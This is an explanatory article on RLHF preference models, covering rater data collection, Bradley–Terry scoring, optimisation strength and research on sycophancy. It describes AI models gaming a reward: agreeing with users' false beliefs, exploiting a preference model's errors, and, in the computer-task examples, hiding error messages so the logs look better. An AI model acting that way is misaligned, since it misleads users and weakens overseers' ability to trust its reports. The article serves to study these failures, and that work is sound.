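# Preference models in RLHF: how raters' limits shape what a language model learns to optimise

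## How a preference model is built from ratings and used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers and choose the better one. A second model, the preference model (often called a reward model), learns to predict those choices and gives each answer a score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarising text, and by 2022 were using it to turn general language models into chat assistants.

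A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which does not by itself make it good at answering questions. Developers can then give it example answers to imitate, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. But these answers are expensive to write, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and qualities like tone or creativity have no single correct version. Collecting preferences is more practical because choosing an answer is easier than writing one. Lambert goes further in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, saying that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

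A rater can choose between two answers without knowing whether either is true. The choice looks the same in the training data whether or not the rater checked.

Raters (also called annotators, labellers or crowdworkers) are the people who compare answers. The policy is the language model being trained, and the base policy is the same model before this training.

### Sampling answers and collecting comparisons

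InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, set the pattern that later systems mostly kept. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts for which raters had written good answers, which gave them a base policy. For each of another 33,000 prompts, they sampled between four and nine answers and had a rater rank them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons for training the preference model. In the last stage, they used 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The policy wrote answers to these and the preference model scored them, so no person had to read them.

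Anthropic collected its comparisons in conversation. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had raters chat with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn the rater saw two possible replies, picked one, and carried on from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The interface also let raters show how strongly they preferred the reply, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally, as a plain win for one side. (A separate dataset on harmful replies worked the other way round, with raters trying to provoke the model and picking the worse reply.)

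### Instructions to raters

What a preference model learns depends on what its raters thought they were choosing. OpenAI used a screening test to select its roughly 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers checked how often these judgements matched their own, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. They also had candidates write answers to delicate prompts and name the groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. None of these four criteria measured subject knowledge.

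The raters who passed got training and written guidelines. When they labelled the training data, they were told to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, ahead of truthfulness. The preference model therefore learned from choices in which a very helpful answer with a factual slip could beat an accurate but less helpful one. The guidelines that OpenAI published, which rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, were for the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch and explained that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have meant hard decisions about when a model should refuse.

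Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave their raters more freedom, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" meant. They hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as good as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. They picked raters by spot-checking how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations were, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They did not filter for the quality of the raters' choices, and later found that the raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

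The longer instructions limited that freedom. They told raters to fact-check specific claims, to distrust statistics and web links, and never to reward a falsehood. They also said that the assistant should always be polite and friendly. Raters therefore had to decide how much weight to give accuracy and manners in a single choice. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking in practice, and they found that raters often preferred replies containing links that did not work, even though a broken link is about the easiest falsehood to expose.

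NVIDIA has released some of the few large sets of human preference data with a full account of how it collected them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for the HelpSteer2 data. Raters first scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then stated an overall preference, on a scale from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and gave a written reason. Three to five people labelled each pair. The researchers kept the three labels closest to one another and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart or cancelled out. This raises agreement a good deal, but the outlying labels it removes may sometimes come from the rater who checked the answers.

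HelpSteer2 can therefore score a wrong answer in clear prose low on correctness and high on coherence, a difference that a ranking would not record. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), went back to a single overall preference with a short reason and focused on the raters instead. It required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming ones. Raters were encouraged to search the web but forbidden to consult a language model.

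### From choices to a score

A preference model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To connect that number with the raters' choices, nearly everyone uses a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

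Equal scores mean an even chance, and the probability climbs towards one as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the preference model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose ten raters compare two answers and seven choose B. The rule gives B a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This lead also minimises the average loss over the ten choices, which is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for no lead and 0.73 for a lead of 2. In practice most pairs get only a few labels, so the preference model has to estimate shares like this 70% from choices on similar pairs.

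Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 to every answer's score changes none of the probabilities, as Liu and colleagues note, so developers choose where to put zero. OpenAI set it at the average score of the answers its raters had written. A score of 3 means that raters would probably prefer the answer to one that scores 1, but not that the answer is true or meets any particular standard of quality.

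More importantly for truthfulness, a lead of 0.85 is the same whatever the raters' reasons for preferring B. Seven raters may have looked the matter up and found that B was right, or they may have looked nothing up and preferred B because it read better. Three raters may also have known the subject and seen that B was wrong, but been outvoted.

A preference model is fitted to many thousands of pairs, so it can partly recover the reasons for raters' choices. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and fitting finds the weights that best predict the choices. Suppose correctness gets a weight of 0.5, confident wording 0.8 and a polite tone 0.55. An answer that is wrong, confident and polite then scores 1.35, and one that is right but hesitant and curt scores 0.5. From the difference of 0.85, the model predicts that 70% of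 raters will choose the wrong answer, and this prediction may be quite accurate. The weight on correctness can only reflect errors that raters noticed. On questions where they cannot tell right from wrong, correctness has no direct effect on their choices, so fitting gives it no weight except to the extent that it correlates with something they can see.

According to Lambert, the single number reflects helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the design of the screen on which they made the choice.

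Even when raters score each attribute separately, training needs a single number to maximise, so someone has to choose how many points of verbosity a point of correctness is worth. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained one preference model to predict all five attributes and another to predict helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer should get the higher score, the helpfulness-only model did slightly better, 93.0 against 92.4. Their best model, at 94.1, combined the helpfulness scores with the overall preferences and did not use the correctness scores, even though they were available. The margins are small, and NVIDIA's team had stopped using RewardBench by 2025 because of flaws in its test pairs, so this is weak evidence that correctness scores are worthless.

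### Training the policy against the score

In the last step the policy writes answers, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which moves in small, bounded steps. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy π writes to it, and π₀ the base policy. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the base policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the base policy would rarely have written. The coefficient τ sets the price of drifting, so a smaller τ means stronger optimisation.

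Developers add the penalty because they do not fully trust the preference model's score. The model has learned from ordinary answers, so its predictions are least reliable on unusual ones, which a policy trained without the penalty might learn to produce.

The policy that maximises this objective writes each answer with a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). Suppose the base policy writes only the two answers from before, equally often, and B's reward is higher by 0.85. At τ = 1 the optimal policy writes B 70% of the time, which matches the raters. This rises to about 84% at τ = 0.5 and 99.98% at τ = 0.1. A low τ therefore turns a seven-to-three split among raters into near-certainty in the policy. That is desirable if the majority was right, but if a pleasant style misled them, the policy now gives the wrong answer almost every time.

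Real training runs stop well short of that optimum, and some developers barely use the penalty. Anthropic set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed under 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, and Bai and colleagues wondered whether they needed it. How far the policy moved must therefore have depended mostly on how long they trained it.

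Best-of-N sampling is a cruder method that skips reinforcement learning. It samples N answers from the base policy and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. The policy doesn't change, but the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. A larger N means stronger optimisation, much as a smaller τ does. Bai and colleagues call this rejection sampling and used it, mostly with N = 16, to gather better answers for their raters to compare. Suppose one in ten answers from the base policy contains an invented but impressive detail, and the preference model always scores such answers above the rest. The user then sees an invented detail 10% of the time with N = 1 and about 81% of the time with N = 16.

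Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the same comparisons without building a separate preference model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives an answer's score as τ · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself. Training then raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the base policy. DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. But it uses the same comparisons and still assumes that they reflect a single score for each answer, so raters' errors still pass into the policy.

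### Three rewards and two gaps

An answer can be measured in three ways. Developers care about the true reward, which is whether the answer is correct. They collect data on human approval, which is whether raters accept the answer. They optimise the proxy reward, which is the score the preference model gives the answer.

The proxy can differ from the true reward for two reasons. Raters can misjudge answers, so their approval does not match the true reward, and the preference model can mispredict their approval. The raters who favoured replies with dead links are a clear example of the first problem.

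On ordinary answers the second gap can be small. Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on comparisons held out from training and found that, for helpfulness, the predicted probabilities matched raters' choices very closely. The match weakened when they trained a policy against a preference model. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate preference model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two models gave the policy's answers similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was being rewarded for exploiting that model's particular errors. Raters' direct comparisons also showed less improvement than the preference models predicted.

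Another example from the same paper is harder to assign to either gap. It compares two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other fluently states that there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250, when there are actually 538 and a candidate needs 270. The preference models scored the fluent answer much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that this answer was unlike anything in the training data, because their researchers had written it and the preference models had learned only from machine-written text. If so, the example belongs to the second gap. But raters who often accepted dead links might well have chosen the fluent answer too, in which case the preference models predicted them correctly and the example belongs to the first gap.

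The gaps need different remedies. Anthropic addressed the second by retraining the preference model about once a week on comparisons of the newest policy's answers, where the model's predictions were weakest. Raters clearly preferred the resulting policies, even when the total amount of data stayed the same, but this test measured only the raters' own preferences. More comparisons from the same people bring the preference model closer to what those people approve of, whether or not they are right.

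Neither gap implies that RLHF must make a model less truthful. Ouyang and colleagues' raters judged that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks such as summarising a given text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check answers to these tasks against the source text, but cases where they have nothing to check against are harder.

### Preference models in 2025 and 2026

Preference models no longer supply all of the reward in this late phase of training, called post-training. Where a program can check the answer, developers increasingly use one to compare the result of a maths problem with the known solution or run code against tests. The introduction to *HelpSteer3-Preference* names maths, logical reasoning and competitive programming as domains for such automatic rewards. It argues that human preferences remain necessary where nobody can easily verify a response, as with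 the pace and plot of a story. It also cites open-weight models from DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen as recent examples of models trained with RLHF, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data. Lambert makes much the same division, with preferences used for questions that have no right answer. Neither source gives the share of a leading commercial model's training that relies on automatic checks or on preferences, since companies rarely publish it.

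Many everyday requests have no single right answer but can still be answered wrongly. Unlike a poem about a goldfish, an explanation of the electoral college, advice on introducing a dog to a cat, or a summary of the evidence on a drug can contain errors that no simple program will detect. When OpenAI sorted the customer prompts behind InstructGPT, open-ended writing made up 46%, open questions 12% and brainstorming 11%. As automatic checks take over the problems with a definite solution, the answers that preference models still score include many factual claims, and catching errors in those claims still depends on raters noticing them.

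## When an imperfect preference model rewards approval over truth: the theory

When raters miss errors, some of their comparisons are wrong. Some of these mistakes cancel out in training, while others come to dominate what the policy writes. Simple algebra can tell them apart, assuming there are enough comparisons for the preference model to learn exactly how often raters choose each answer, and enough training for the policy to reach the best trade-off between score and drift. Real systems meet neither condition, so the results predict the direction of a change better than its size.

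### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the optimal policy from the previous section is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

Here Z, the average of exp(r(y)/τ) over the base policy's answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result into the training objective:

objective = τ · log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the one policy that maximises the objective.

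For any two answers A and B, the optimal policy multiplies the base policy's odds of giving A rather than B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/τ). Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the raters' odds of preferring A to B. Training therefore multiplies the base odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 0.1 that is the tenth power, which turns a 58 to 42 split among raters into a factor of about 25.

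### Which traits become more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this formula means for any trait that an answer may have. Their main interest is sycophancy, which is endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is false or unwarranted. Let g(y) be 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest. Under the optimal policy, the average of g is the base policy's average of g · exp(r/τ), divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's average of g leaves

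change in the trait = Cov₀(g, exp(r/τ)) / Z,

where Cov₀ is the covariance over the base policy's answers. Since Z is positive, the trait grows exactly when it goes together with a high exponentiated score among the answers that the base policy already writes. (Shapira and colleagues write the strength of optimisation as β, which equals 1/τ.)

Optimising for raters' preferences can change how often a model's answers are true, even if raters don't reward truth itself. Suppose a preference model's score depends only on how confident an answer sounds, and half of the base policy's answers sound confident. If 80% of the confident answers and 50% of the hesitant ones are true, strong optimisation raises the share of true answers from 65% towards 80%. If instead 50% of the confident answers and 80% of the hesitant ones are true, the same optimisation lowers the share from 65% towards 50%. So whether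 rewarding confidence damages truthfulness depends partly on whether the base policy's confident answers are true more often than its hesitant ones.

### An invented example with experts and non-experts

The following numbers are invented. A question has a true answer in hedged wording and a false one in confident wording. Experts prefer the true answer 90% of the time, and non-experts prefer it 30%. The base policy gives the false answer 20% of the time.

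If 20% of the raters are experts, the true answer wins 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% of comparisons. The preference model then scores the false answer higher by ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. At τ = 0.1 the optimal policy gives the false answer about 86% of the time. If half of the raters are experts, the true answer wins 60% of comparisons, and the optimal policy almost never gives the false one.

| Raters | Comparisons won by the true answer | Score lead of the false answer | False answers at τ = 1 | False answers at τ = 0.1 |
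|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 30% | 0.85 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 20% experts | 42% | 0.32 | 26% | 86% |
| One third experts | 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 50% experts | 60% | −0.41 | 14% | 0.4% |
| 20% experts, the rest choosing at random | 58% | −0.32 | 15% | 1% |

The preference model predicts its raters' preferences perfectly in every row, so all of the harm comes from the gap between what raters approve of and what is true. The direction of the effect changes when experts make up a third of the raters.

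Optimisation cannot amplify a false answer that the base policy never gives. Shapira and colleagues infer that the effect practically vanishes when the base policy is confident in its own knowledge. That is right for weak optimisation, but stronger optimisation can make even a rare false answer common. When 20% of raters are experts and the base policy gives the false answer 1% of the time, optimisation raises that rate to 20% at τ = 0.1 and about 87% at τ = 0.05.

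Strong optimisation can also reverse a trend, because the exponential puts most of the weight on the very highest scores. In a case adapted from one of their counterexamples, half of the base policy's answers agree with the user, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the user, and 99% of these score 0 while 1% score 3. The agreeing answers have a much higher average score, and at τ = 1 their share grows from 50% to about 70%. At τ = 0.25 it shrinks to about 3%, because the few corrections that score 3 receive most of the weight. A few sycophantic answers with extremely high scores could cause the opposite reversal.

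Best-of-N follows a similar rule, except that only the order of the scores matters. The change in the trait is N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. In the invented example, a lead of 0.001 would therefore do as much harm as one of 0.32. When 20% of the raters are experts, best-of-16 returns the false answer 97% of the time.

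### Comparisons that favour agreement

Optimisation can only amplify a bias that the scores already have, which comes from the raters' comparisons. For sycophancy, the relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in such a pair, and average them over the mixed pairs that the base policy would produce to get the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices, this statistic equals the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. A positive value means that weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic.

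The average log-odds of agreement beating correction can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the remaining one in ten are so servile that they win only 2%. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are −0.02, because the rare heavy defeats weigh so much in the average. The negative sign is a poor guide to anything but very weak optimisation. At τ = 1, a policy that began with half of its answers agreeing ends with 57%, because it drops the servile answers and gives the other agreeing answers more often.

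Raters' choices may also not fit a single scale. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case with four answers, where the statistic is 0.32 but the fitted preference model scores agreement lower, by 0.07. They prove that the prediction holds if the tilt is large compared with the preference model's average error on mixed pairs.

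Raters may favour an answer that agrees with the user because it seems supportive, even if they do not share the user's belief, or because they hold the same misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. In Anthropic's early data, raters played both roles, chatting with the model and picking its replies.

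### A test on public preference models

To find out how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues examined three public preference models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their prompts came from SycophancyEval, which takes factual questions from sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and adds pressure from the user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does but aren't sure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers told a language model to support the user in 64 answers and to be accurate and correct the user in another 64. They then scored all 128 answers with the preference models.

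The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three preference models, so the larger ones were no better.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a separate model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic where correction had. This result was expected, since the same preference model measured the gap and selected the answers, but it was not guaranteed. The gap came from the average score of answers written on instruction, whereas best-of-N picks the top scorer among answers the model writes without such instructions. A PPO-trained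 version of the same model was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one, though this compares only one pair of models.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of drift. Telling a model to support the user may make its answers warmer and more assertive as well as more agreeable, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. Not every prompt contains a false belief, either. One of the three sample prompts they print asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. They also note that deployed systems often use much larger, proprietary preference models, which may have a stronger or weaker tilt.

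### A penalty on agreement

The same mathematics yields a correction. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to π*, in KL divergence, among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. Ordinary training reaches it if developers subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief, with

λ = τ · log(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the base policy's averages of exp(r/τ) over agreeing and correcting answers. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the penalty is zero. In the invented example, a penalty of this form on the false answer equals its whole lead of 0.32 and returns the policy to giving it 20% of the time. It does not go below that, so errors the base policy already made remain.

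Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the score and found less sycophancy under best-of-N. A practical version needs a detector of agreement, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a claim through selective framing. The harder requirement is identifying the prompts in which the user is wrong, since the penalty applies only to those. If it applied to every prompt, it would also discourage the policy from agreeing with users who are right.

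### Random and systematic error among raters

In the last row of the table above, four raters in five choose at random and the policy still becomes more truthful. Random choices favour neither answer, so the experts' preference determines which answer wins more often on average, however few experts there are. Random error weakens the overall preference, so detecting it takes more comparisons. With only 1% experts, the true answer wins 50.4% of comparisons, and it would take about 62,500 comparisons of such pairs for the margin above 50% to reach two standard errors.

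Because non-experts prefer the false answer 70% of the time, their errors don't average out, and collecting more data only gives a more precise estimate of the true answer's 42% win rate. Deciding each pair by a majority vote of three randomly drawn raters makes the result worse, lowering that rate to 38%.

One response is to account for differences between raters. *PEBS* (2026) starts from the point that pooling everyone's judgements fits an average rater who matches no actual one. It adjusts for how each person uses a 0–100 rating scale, an idea psychometricians were using by 1960. This helps when one rater is harsher than another, but stretching or shifting scores cannot help when both raters prefer the false answer.

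Other methods estimate how far to trust each rater. In the usual formulation, which Liu and colleagues review, rater k has a reliability parameter α:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(α · (r(A) − r(B))).

A rater with a large α follows the scores closely, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative α tends to prefer the answer with the lower score. α is hard to estimate without knowing which answers are correct. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between inferring the true preference from conflicting judgements and inferring each rater's reliability from that preference. *REALM* (2026) learns one expertise value per annotator and ranked the annotators correctly in all fifteen tests. On four tasks with several possible labels, it estimated the expertise of an annotator with a true value of 0.9 at between 0.81 and 0.99. On a task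 with only two labels, where expertise is much harder to identify, the estimate was 0.28. That last figure is worrying because a comparison of two answers also has only two possible outcomes.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) allows α, the trust placed in each rater, to be negative, so that training can learn from a consistently wrong rater by reversing their choices. But reversing the sign of every score and every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether three raters are right and one is reversed, or one is right and three are reversed. The method starts with equal scores and equal trust, so its first step follows the majority. In simulations, it learned the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, but in none with one reliable rater and three reversed ones.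 Another test covered all 66 mixtures of ten reliable, random and reversed raters. The method succeeded about 99% of the time where reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, almost regardless of how many chose at random.

This would backfire in the invented example with 20% experts. Because 58% of the choices favour the false answer, the method would mistake the experts for the reversed raters. If it fitted all the choices exactly, it would reverse the experts' nine-to-one preference and raise the false answer's lead from 0.32 to about 2.2.

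A non-expert rater may be reliable on cooking but easily misled on pharmacology, which a single reliability score per rater cannot represent. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) therefore lets reliability vary with the context. It also puts confidence bounds around the reward scores and uses the lower bound in best-of-N, so an answer with an uncertain score is less likely to be chosen. These bounds help when there are too few comparisons, but not when raters share a mistake, because more comparisons then narrow the bounds around the wrong score.

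A small set of comparisons with known answers would show which raters to trust. Hosseini and colleagues mention an earlier method by Czempin and colleagues that uses a trusted set in roughly this way. The experts' ability to certify that set then matters more than how many experts there are.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A careful expert can also be wrong when they can't see the relevant evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with models that carry out tasks on a computer, where the rater sees only a log. The rater has the right values, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers whichever log suggests the better expected outcome. Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything. When each course of events always produces the same log, the preference model learns only how good a course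 of events looks to the rater, even from unlimited comparisons, and the policy learns to maximise that.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy is worse than the best possible policy, it must show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the policy looks better than the best one and, on average, leads the rater to overestimate its results by more. In "overjustification", the policy gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving last week's work to a supervisor and leaves no time for the next steps. Neither fault requires the model to intend it, and the proof extends to DPO.

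In their first example, the model installs software and can suppress error messages. A rater who sees no message about the second program cannot tell whether the model skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −8 and skipping 0 (these values are invented). Hiding a failure is then worse than showing it, but looks better to the rater whenever they put the chance of a hidden failure below five in eight.

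The second example involves a program that produces no message when it installs successfully. If the rater is 90% confident that silence means success, the trained policy skips the installation, which also produces no message. If the rater is only 10% confident, the policy turns on long, detailed logging that the rater dislikes, to show that it installed the program. Telling raters to be more suspicious may therefore replace one fault with the other.

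Lang and colleagues add that a rater who sees everything but does not fully understand it may also miss a falsehood. A rater who cannot follow a long proof can judge only its conclusion and presentation, which is close to seeing only part of it. Domain knowledge helps a rater check the proof, but not find an error that a log omits.

Developers can sometimes correct for this by modelling what the rater believes. The rater's choices depend only on the average value of the outcomes that could have produced each log. If an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the model was set to hide errors, so the separate values of those two outcomes can't be worked out from the rater's comparisons. A preference model could give an arbitrarily high score to the outcome where the model was set to hide errors and still fit the choices perfectly. In the logging example there is no such ambiguity,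 and the choices do determine the values. Lang and colleagues tested four cases with simulated raters in which ordinary RLHF failed, and modelling the rater's belief led to the best policy in three. They attribute one of the three to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. The correction also needs a good description of the rater's beliefs, though they prove that small errors in this description do little damage when there is no ambiguity.

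### Can more preference data remove sycophancy?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. The argument is philosophical, with no new experiments. Cheng reasons that asking raters which answer is better reduces their judgement of accuracy, tone, detail and much else to a single choice. In Cheng's account, that choice loses most of the judgement but still reflects agreement with the user, because agreement is a simple surface feature that correlates with perceived quality. Cheng would rather ask raters what is wrong with an answer, arguing that errors are separate and checkable.

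Cheng cites the covariance result in support, but Shapira and colleagues prove only that sycophancy grows if agreement covaries positively with the exponentiated score, and shrinks if correction does. In their test, correction scored higher on most prompts, and best-of-N reduced sycophancy on those. In the invented example, rater pools with 20% and 50% experts supply the same amount of data in the same format but push the policy in opposite directions. Cheng is right if the claim is only that more comparisons from the same misled raters will not help. It does not follow that better raters, or the same raters with better ways to check answers, could not help. Shapira and colleagues share some of Cheng's pessimism. They think it is often infeasible to eliminate human bias at the source, and they see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models.

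The loss of information in a single choice is also less serious than Cheng suggests. One comparison provides little information, but the share of raters who choose each answer indicates how much the answers' scores differ. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unlimited comparisons determine the values up to a constant when raters see everything and choose according to the Bradley–Terry rule. But no number of comparisons can supply information that never reached the raters. Cheng's claim holds in that case, though for a different reason, and asking for errors instead of preferences would not solve this problem, because a rater who cannot see that a confident answer is false cannot mark it as false.

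One of Cheng's main pieces of evidence has the same limitation. In that study, researchers penalised a model for wrong solutions to mathematics problems, without rewarding right ones, and matched the results of standard reinforcement learning. The problems had known answers, so the training signal did not depend on raters noticing mistakes. Cheng also concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive preferences, and proposes using constraints for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. This division might stop a rater's liking for a pleasant tone from affecting the judgement of accuracy, provided that whoever checks the facts can recognise an error.

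## What statistical studies of preference data show about raters

Whether RLHF makes a policy more truthful depends partly on how much weight raters give to correctness compared with everything else they notice. Researchers can estimate those weights from existing comparisons by recording how the two answers in each pair differ, for instance in length, politeness or agreement with the user, and fitting a regression that predicts the rater's choice from those differences. The method covers thousands of ordinary choices with little effort, but nobody controlled which features appeared together in the answers, so the results are correlations.

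### Agreement with the user and truthfulness

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave the first systematic account of how raters' choices might produce sycophancy. Earlier work had found sycophancy mainly in artificial tests, where users introduced themselves as holding some view. Sharma and colleagues found it in more ordinary tasks, across five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers then examined the feedback.

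They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or better at matching the user's beliefs. Each verdict φ was +1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. The regression then gives every feature a weight α:

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

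A Bradley–Terry model with a score built from named features predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs held out from fitting, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data (roughly 72%).

Even the strongest feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred by only about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped. Agreement with the user still ranked near the top when Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression on six subsets of the data and again with individual features removed, though assertiveness sometimes ranked higher.

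The weights on agreement and truthfulness are hard to compare directly. The agreement figure is the sum of two weights, one for views the user stated and one for views the user implied, because the two overlapped too much to separate. GPT-4 could see agreement in the text but had to judge truthfulness without an answer key. Sharma and colleagues checked its labels by hand, got similar results with Claude 2, and argue that a few labelling errors matter little in such a large dataset. But random errors in the truthfulness labels shrink the weight on truthfulness however many pairs there are, and errors that GPT-4 shares with the raters inflate it.

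### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Climate change is a hoax" was among the easiest and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" among the hardest. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. To produce the sycophantic answer, the researchers instructed a model to deceive, sampled 4,096 responses from it, and used a preference model to pick a persuasive paragraph in favour of the misconception. The truthful answer either said only that the claim seemed wrong or also explained why.

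The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic paragraph above the bare correction 95% of the time. Since the bare correction was a single short sentence, this may reflect a preference for explanation as much as for agreement. In the fairer comparison, with corrections that included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

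Five crowdworkers compared each sycophantic answer with the explained correction, for a total of 1,330 judgements. They also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as difficulty rose. The researchers had told them not to check outside sources, so that their position would resemble that of raters working in a field they don't know. None of the crowdworkers was the user in the prompt, so when they preferred the sycophantic answer, it was because the answer was persuasive or matched a misconception of their own. Raters who judge replies to their own opinions might do worse.

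The misconceptions are an imperfect answer key. One author checked the ones GPT-4 wrote, and the paper warns that some of the statements may be true. The hardest group also includes claims such as "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic", whose truth depends a good deal on what counts as an epidemic.

### What best-of-N did to sycophancy

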